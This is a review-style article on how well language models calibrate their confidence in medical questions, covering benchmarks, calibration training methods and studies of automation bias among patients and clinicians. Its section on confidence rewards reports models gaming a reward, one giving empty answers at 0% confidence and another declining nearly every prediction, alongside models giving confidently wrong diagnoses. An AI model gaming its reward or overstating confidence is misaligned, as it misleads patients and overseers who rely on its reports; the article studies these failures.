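Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested GPT-5 and four older models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.9%. Its calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o, and 3.4% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. This is an improvement on the pattern seen in 2024, though the paper doesn't include an AUROC for either model.

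This didn't carry over fully to medical images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 quiz cases with five options each and collected 20 answers per case. They compared the confidence stated in the first answer with the share of the 20 answers that agreed. They also tried a combined score: an option's share of the answers multiplied by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 answers chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A would score 48.

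| Model | First answers right | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, but its stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, and sampling worked much better. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, asking for its confidence worked slightly better than either alternative, although with 94 cases most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5's calibration error for stated confidence was 0.18, much higher than on the written exam questions. Part of that difference may be noise, since small samples tend to inflate this measure.

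GPT-4o shows why agreement between repeated answers can be a poor guide to accuracy. Its answers were about as repeatable as Gemini 3 Pro's, yet even its majority answers were right less than half the time. It often repeated the same wrong answer, so asking again would not have revealed the error.

### Missing information and missing answers

Patients rarely provide all the information a good answer needs, so researchers have tried to reproduce that uncertainty. Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings to their 500 questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence. Under the strongest warning, GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5%.

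They interpret this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warnings did not remove any facts from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. A well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence steady, so GPT-5's behaviour was arguably correct. A better test would delete a detail that changes the answer, such as the feverish baby's age, and check whether confidence falls.

Their other test removed the right option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Any other choice was now wrong.

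| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but when it did answer, its confidence was a better warning of errors. About 23% of its wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with about 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 would therefore be the better choice for readers who can see the confidence scores, but GPT-4o would be better for those who see only the answers, because it abstains more often.

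The wording of the abstention option may have made the models look worse. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer was not listed, so "None of the above" would have been a more accurate option.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this wording matters in 17 models, including GPT-5.2, using two sets of exam questions and difficult real cases from the *JAMA* journals. It also varied the number of wrong options from one to three or four. Accuracy fell as wrong options were added, but it fell less for larger models. On the American exam questions, going from one wrong option to two lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 7 for the largest.

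The researchers then replaced the right answer with a way to abstain. On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. When offered "I don't know" instead, it chose that in only 25% of cases, and when offered "I need assistance", in 20%. Picking at random among the four options would give 25%. On average across the models, "None of the above" was chosen most often and "I need assistance" least often on all three sets of questions.

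Guo and colleagues conclude that models avoid admitting uncertainty or asking for help, and they attribute this to training on human approval, but their experiment does not test that cause. Choosing "none of the above" also means rejecting every listed answer, whereas choosing "I don't know" means reporting a lack of knowledge. A model that wrongly rates a listed answer as plausible has no reason to choose either.

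The results were more troubling when Guo and colleagues offered both options together. They told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were unsure. On average, the models chose "I don't know" for 5% of the *JAMA* cases and a wrong answer for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time on each set of questions. A health chatbot may therefore hardly ever say it doesn't know, even when it is told it can.

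Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and report that it generally grows with model size. The gap also widens when accuracy rises and abstention stays the same, so larger models are not necessarily less cautious. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%, although the paper's discussion describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models. Asking models to reason step by step raised average abstention by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the questions.

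### Confident misdiagnoses in radiology

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) compares leading models with human experts on difficult imaging cases. The first version measured accuracy. The best model scored about 30% in September 2025, but by 20 November Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%. That was above the 45% scored by radiology trainees but well below the 83% scored by board-certified radiologists, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

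RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the benchmark gave 200 cases to 16 models. For each case, a model either gave a diagnosis and rated its confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A right diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number of points, and "I don't know" scored zero.

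The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses. Open models and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The research team says several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often.

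Like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, this scoring penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. A wrong answer loses only as much as a right answer gains, which is a mild penalty by medical standards. A heavier penalty would favour models that hand over more cases. The team has announced a full paper but had not published it when The Decoder reported the scores, so outsiders could not yet check how it compared the radiologists with the models.

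### Why exam calibration may not carry over to advice

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a patient's question doesn't come with a fixed list of answers that normally includes the right one. Testoni and Calixto point out that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so no one can calculate a probability for each. The models in their study wrote free-form answers but still had to choose one of four options, which kept the grading simple.

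Answer length probably explains why token probabilities did well for Bentegeac and colleagues and poorly for Testoni and Calixto. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter, which represented the whole decision. Testoni and Calixto averaged over long answers, where most tokens are grammar and stock phrases that any model predicts easily, so a doubtful dose hardly changes the average. The models and questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

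A single confidence percentage doesn't suit a long reply. Advice to the parent of a feverish seven-week-old may include a likely cause, a temperature threshold and a deadline for getting help. If the reply ends with "90% confident", the parent can't tell which part is in doubt. High confidence could be justified for the claim that most fevers are viral but not for the advice that this family wait until morning. A useful estimate would apply to the advice to wait, because following it could harm the baby.

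Researchers also need to decide whether free-text advice is right before they can measure calibration. Exams have answer keys, but HealthBench showed that physicians do not always agree on how to grade free text. Sampling has a similar difficulty, because a person, or more often another model, must judge whether two replies mean the same thing. If one reply recommends seeing a doctor tonight and another recommends seeing one next week, software that grouped them together would report agreement even though they differ on urgency, which matters most.

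## Can training make a model admit uncertainty?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, usually with little loss of right answers. The clearest results come from small models answering general-knowledge and mathematics questions. In medicine, trained models are better at detecting when a patient's notes lack the evidence for a firm diagnosis, but they also wrongly flag many notes that have enough. On one difficult set of medical images, training lowered a model's confidence without making that confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

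### How a reward can favour truthful confidence

A reward given only for right answers encourages guessing, just as accuracy-only tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

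Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also earns a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

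For example, a model may have a 70% chance of being right if it answers that a dose is 5 mg and a 20% chance if it answers 10 mg. Answering 5 mg with 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for claiming 100% confidence and 0.33 for claiming 30%. Answering 10 mg with 20% confidence, which is also accurate, scores only 0.04.

The training program checks each answer against a key, and over thousands of questions the model learns which kinds it tends to get wrong, without ever being given the value of p. The method therefore needs questions with known answers.

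### Why the reward must also pay for right answers

A reward consisting only of the confidence penalty lets the model give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. When Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had already learned to answer questions, its accuracy fell to zero. Its calibration was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers and stated 0% confidence in them.

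A logarithmic penalty can bring the loophole back even when right answers earn a point. If q is the model's stated confidence, the penalty adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. An honest guess at 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0.

To test this, Damani and colleagues had models predict the next of five possible outcomes after seeing at most five earlier ones. The model trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time. The one trained with the logarithmic penalty declined to predict in nearly every case and was never right. On ordinary reading questions, the logarithmic model did not fail in this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared model.

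### Results on general questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They trained a second copy of the model by rewarding it only for right answers, and ran a similar comparison on mathematics problems.

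| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Right answers and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
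| Mathematics | Right answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the copy trained only on right answers almost always rated its confidence between 90% and 100%. Telling it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a rating lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward reduced the error far more than the instruction did.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers to one question. On mathematics, a separate program trained to predict the model's mistakes was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the confidence reward and 0.36 without it.

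### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole differently. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only the confidence. Since the answer is fixed, the model cannot raise its score by giving a worse one. The paper uses the logarithmic reward, capped at the extremes. Before rescaling, the penalty for stating 90% confidence is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, while the penalty for 50% is 0.69 either way.

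Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at about 63%. Checking whether repeated answers agreed gave a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82. They also tested two versions of Leng and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence, which gave calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, close to the original 0.35.

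The model trained on trivia also improved on MedQA's medical exam questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Some of what it learned carried over to medicine, although its AUROC was still below the usual minimum of 0.7. It also answered only about half the questions correctly. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to commercial assistants.

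### Recognising that a patient's notes are incomplete

Clinicians are often unsure because a test result or symptom is missing from the record. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models called ConfiDx to recognise such cases. ConfiDx learns by imitating worked examples, with no reward for calibration.

The examples came from 24,367 notes from a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. Software marked the evidence in each note that met professional criteria for the diagnosis, then hid some of it in half the notes. Experts checked that the edited notes still pointed to the same disease. The models learned to name the most likely diagnosis, explain it, judge whether there was enough evidence, and list what was missing.

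Before training, the best of the four models, each with about 70 billion parameters, flagged only 5.7% of the incomplete notes. After training, the models flagged between 59% and 66%. A model could reach 100% by flagging every note, but Zhou and colleagues also report F1, a score that accounts for false alarms. The highest F1 scores imply that about 77% of the flags were right and that about a fifth of the complete notes were wrongly flagged.

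The models did worse on diseases they had not seen in training. They flagged 47% of the incomplete notes on average and, judging by the average F1 score, only about 53% of their flags were right. Half of all the notes on these diseases were incomplete, so random flags would have been right almost as often. In notes from a second hospital, which covered diseases from training, about two-thirds of the flags were right.

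The trained models were worse at explaining doubt than at detecting it. On the main test, they correctly gave only 21% to 25% of the reasons the evidence was incomplete, up from about 2% before training. A clinician who knows only that something is missing still has to work out what to ask or test.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports. They gave every model the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked whether the evidence was sufficient. The larger models were right in 45% to 65% of cases. Versions of ConfiDx scored 80% to 90% on these reports and a second set of 15. The samples are small, and the larger models date from 2024 and early 2025.

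In another test, clinicians diagnosed 200 cases before seeing ConfiDx's output. Working alone, they outperformed ConfiDx on every task. With its help, a pair of specialists in liver disease and emergency medicine improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% at explaining it, but their diagnoses hardly improved. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the two specialists had been wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them and in only 10 of the 158 where it agreed.

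*The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the study, concludes that this training makes language models more useful in the clinic. The evidence doesn't show this, because the clinicians were reviewing old notes rather than treating patients.

### Medical images

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each model answered every question ten times in four versions: the original, one with a black image, one with different wrong options, and one with both changes. The share of right answers became the target for the model's confidence. If hiding the image made a model less accurate, its confidence was supposed to fall by the same amount.

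For one model, MedGemma-4B, training improved calibration without making confidence useful for spotting errors. The training questions came from OmniMedVQA, the easiest of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

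On MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, the model became much less confident overall, which was appropriate given its low accuracy. But its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as was true of every other method Senoglu and colleagues tried on this benchmark. They suggest that a model that is right only about a fifth of the time has too little information to identify its correct answers.

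Another approach is to give the model a list of possible decisions and train it to assign a probability to each, rather than write its confidence. In *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), this reduced the mismatch between probabilities and outcomes by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, compared with a model trained to write its answers. Accuracy was similar, except that the new model was worse at counting blood cells. The new model also received more training information per image, so the format may not explain all of the reduction in mismatch. The method needs a fixed list of options and does not cover free-text advice.

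### The cost of declining to answer

A tool can look safer just by answering fewer questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a new version declines 30 of the 100, including 15 that the old version got right. The new version gives 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The supplier could advertise 93% accuracy, but 15 people no longer get a correct answer.

Declining questions helps less if the model's confidence is no guide to which answers are right, as on MedXpertQA. Declining 30 questions would then remove about 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, leaving accuracy on the rest at 80%.

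Buyers therefore need three figures together: accuracy, the abstention rate and the number of right answers lost. The double-checking safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 did well by this standard, because it removed about four wrong answers for every right one it lost.

Some researchers reward abstention directly, for example with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The model then gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so it learns to judge whether the chance is above 50%, but not what the chance is. When Damani and colleagues tried this, the calibration error was 0.31, ten times that of their own method. To measure the model's confidence, they told it never to abstain during the test, so the result doesn't show how many useful answers it would have withheld. They also warn that a model rewarded for declining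 hard questions may stop attempting them and never learn to answer them.

A fixed reward for abstaining also does not account for what happens to the user next. Tang and Chen point out that an underconfident model leaves people with cases that software could have handled. In a hospital, this adds to someone's workload. Refusing to answer the parent of a feverish seven-week-old could delay urgent care, so it should not earn the same reward as declining to guess the dose of a rare drug.

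### From percentages to calibrated prose

A model can give an honest percentage and still write misleading prose. Damani and colleagues' model puts its confidence in a separate field, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues deliberately leave their model's answer unchanged. Either model could write "This is a viral infection" and then report 60% confidence. If a chatbot displayed only the sentence, the reader wouldn't see the confidence figure.

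Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train a model to express uncertainty in its prose. They judge a text by the beliefs readers form from it. For example, if readers of a model's case reports give various diagnoses a 60% chance each, about 60% of those diagnoses should turn out to be right.

The training has two steps. First, the model writes many answers to the same request, and another language model combines them into one paragraph. The more often a claim appears in the answers, the more confidence the paragraph expresses in it, either in words or as a percentage. The model learns to imitate these paragraphs. In the second step, a reader, or a program standing in for one, uses the model's text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right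 answer.

This reward discourages both bluffing and uninformative caution. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and the model's first choice has a 60% chance of being right. If the text conveys this and the reader divides the other 40% equally, the average reward is about −1.11. If the text gives no useful information, the reader stays at 25% for each diagnosis and the average reward is −1.39. If it persuades the reader to put 97% on the first choice and 1% on each of the others, the average reward falls to −1.86.

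Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. In tests with human and language-model readers, its text was significantly better calibrated than text from versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

The method depends on who is reading, because Band and colleagues define calibration for a particular reader. A doctor and a parent may draw different conclusions from "fairly sure", so a developer who trained a model on doctors' forecasts would need to test it again with patients.

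## How do patients and clinicians respond to confident answers that are wrong?

In questionnaires, members of the public rate inaccurate AI health answers nearly as highly as accurate ones. Clinicians know enough to catch many of the errors, but in randomised trials their diagnoses still got worse when the AI advice was wrong. Researchers call this automation bias: people accept a machine's advice when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it. Clinicians also disregard some correct advice, so telling them to distrust AI would prevent some mistakes but cause others.

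### How the public rates inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Under the study's scoring rule, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

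The researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. In the main one, each person read ten questions, each with one answer. The answers were chosen at random from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and participants did not know who had written them. These are the average ratings from the 96 people who passed the screening, on a scale from 1 to 5 except in the first row.

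| Rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would then seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants judged most of the low-accuracy answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as the other answers. Shekar and colleagues report significant differences only between the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers, in the first three rows. People may have sensed that some AI answers were weaker, but the effect was small.

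The doctors' ratings are an easy standard to match because their answers were forum posts averaging 47 words, some with obvious typing errors. Such posts are a poor guide to what a doctor would say in a consultation. The paper also counts the wish to seek medical attention as a possible harm, since the visit might be unnecessary. But after a bad answer, a visit may protect the patient, and the study did not assess which visits were needed.

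In another of the experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the third experiment, 100 people read answers labelled at random as coming from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the labels made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy ones. On this evidence, telling patients that they are reading AI output is honest but does little to protect them from its mistakes.

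### What the ratings leave uncertain

"Low accuracy" in this study does not always mean wrong. An answer got that label if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so some of these answers may have been only incomplete or debatable. The physicians who assigned the labels also knew they were judging AI. Six other physicians who rated the same answers without knowing the source scored the AI's and the doctors' about equally, while those who knew scored the AI's significantly lower. Using different physicians for the two sets of ratings makes the comparison less reliable, but the study probably overstates how readily people accept plainly false advice.

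Shekar and colleagues did not vary how confident the answers sounded, either. Someone on HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", a tentative answer that could still mislead the patient.

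The participants, mostly aged 18 to 49, were also imagining someone else's problem. We can't tell from their ratings whether a person with real chest pain would check an answer more carefully or cling to the first reassuring one.

Surveys of real users come closer to measuring behaviour. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey published in 2024 in which 67.9% of ChatGPT users reported scepticism about its output, yet 35.6% had sought referrals and 31% had changed medications on its guidance. DeVerna and colleagues call this a striking gap between what people say and what they do.

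The gap may be smaller than it looks. The sceptics and the people who changed their medications add up to 98.9%, so if both figures cover the same respondents, the two groups need not overlap, and the trusting third of users could have made all the changes. The 31% figure is still worrying, although it doesn't show how many of those people spoke to a doctor first or whether the changes harmed them.

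Sources help only readers who open them. DeVerna and colleagues report that one of them left an emergency room with a diagnosis of gallstones and the advice to watch his diet. When he searched online, an AI summary described a diet for getting rid of gallstones and cited a Mayo Clinic article that dismissed the diet as ineffective and risky. They argue that readers may take polished language as a sign of reliability and not check the source, although one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

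### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports the best-known case of harm after a chatbot's health advice. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he mentioned no medicines or supplements. His blood tests were abnormal, with a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre (normal range 98 to 108), according to El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reproduces the findings.

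The reading was misleading because common laboratory methods can register bromide as chloride. The man had worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he bought the bromide online. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that bromide poisoning was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century.

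Nobody has established what ChatGPT told the man, and his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show what he asked or what answer he got. Some press reports claim more than the evidence supports. Digital Trends, for example, states as fact that ChatGPT told him to swap table salt for sodium bromide.

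Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received correct chemistry and applied it to his food. If so, the mistake was not asking what the substitute was for, which is the same mistake as overlooking the age of a feverish baby. A pharmacist would probably have asked.

An OpenAI spokesperson referred Live Science to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This disclosure covers the product as a whole and doesn't mention bromide, and a man who thinks he is asking about nutrition may not see that it applies to him.

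### Why this kind of harm is hard to count

*The invisible risks of AI-generated health information*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Health*, uses the bromide case to argue that harm from chatbots mostly goes unseen (title as given in Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*). Kaicheng Yang of Binghamton University, a co-author, also worked on the preprint by DeVerna and colleagues.

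A chatbot's advice stays on the company's platform, whereas a doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart and a suspected side effect of a drug can go into a national reporting system. If the chatbot's advice makes someone ill, their doctor may have no record of the advice, the patient has nowhere to report the harm, and independent researchers can't measure how often this happens. According to 24 Chasa's *Учени сигнализират*, the paper adds that the man in the bromide case could not retrieve his conversation.

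The argument is sound, but it only explains why there are no good figures. The bromide case came to light because the poisoning was bizarre and the man eventually described what he had done. Someone who waited two months to show a doctor a lump because a chatbot had called it harmless would look like any other patient who came in late. Published cases therefore overrepresent strange harms relative to common ones. Benefits are just as hard to see, since nobody writes case reports about people who got to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to go.

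Doctors could learn more by asking patients whether they use AI, since the American Medical Association's survey suggests that many don't mention it. Yang and his co-authors want companies to give users access to their health conversations and build ways to flag and investigate bad advice. Many chatbots already keep a history that a patient could show a doctor, so a reporting channel would probably add more than access would. Yang told Independent en Español that companies can't be relied on to build one because it would go against their financial interests, and he called for independent monitoring.

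### Physicians given flawed advice

In trials with clinicians, researchers know exactly which advice was wrong, so they can measure effects that case reports can't. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

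Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

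Physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

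The averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the altered and unaltered cases were equally hard, and those physicians did as well as the first group on the three unaltered ones, their leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), nearly 30 points below the first group. They still got most of the altered cases right, so the flawed advice misled only some physicians on some cases.

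The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help that correct advice would have given, and the published comparison can't separate the two. It also can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation. Wrong advice still affected physicians after twenty hours of instruction, but it might have affected untrained ones more.

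Errors in half the cases would also be unusual in practice. Physicians may grow suspicious after repeated bad recommendations but stop checking after fifty good ones. If so, real tools could mislead clinicians less often than in the trial, but clinicians would be less likely to catch each error. The trial was too short to test this.

### A 2026 trial of warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design with a newer model and added a safeguard. In this study, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from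 three language models from different families.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial doesn't measure how much automation bias remained after the warnings. The warned physicians also got both cues together, so the effect of the general figure can't be separated from that of the traffic light.

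The planted errors may have made the warning system look better than it would be in a hospital. Three other models can easily flag a mistake that a researcher has typed into ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to flag one that ChatGPT makes itself if all four learned it from similar text. Wording and display can clearly change how much physicians rely on advice, but a traffic-light warning helps them only when the system chooses the right colour.

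### Explanations that should have exposed the error

Clinicians can also follow a wrong prediction that comes without persuasive prose. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a model that reads chest X-rays. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states.

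According to The Hospitalist, each participant took a web survey of nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and X-rays. For each case they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases they worked through unaided, was 73%. In six other cases they saw predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the participants also got an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

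The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations for the biased model highlighted areas of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice this easily and stop relying on the predictions. Participants mostly kept relying on them. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have, which lowered specificity, and the explanations did little to prevent this.

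Bad predictions did far more damage than good ones did good, which allows a rough calculation of how many bad ones a hospital could tolerate. Let s be the share of patients for whom a tool behaves like the biased model, and suppose it behaves like the standard model for the rest. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − s) × 2.9 − s × 11.3

which is zero when s is about 0.20. If a fifth of the predictions were biased, the tool would do nothing for overall accuracy, and beyond that it would do harm. With explanations, the break-even share rises to about 0.33. These figures come from a survey without real patients, and clinicians might respond differently to errors they met only occasionally.

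Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an image showing what had influenced it. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice or a second look may account for part of the improvement.

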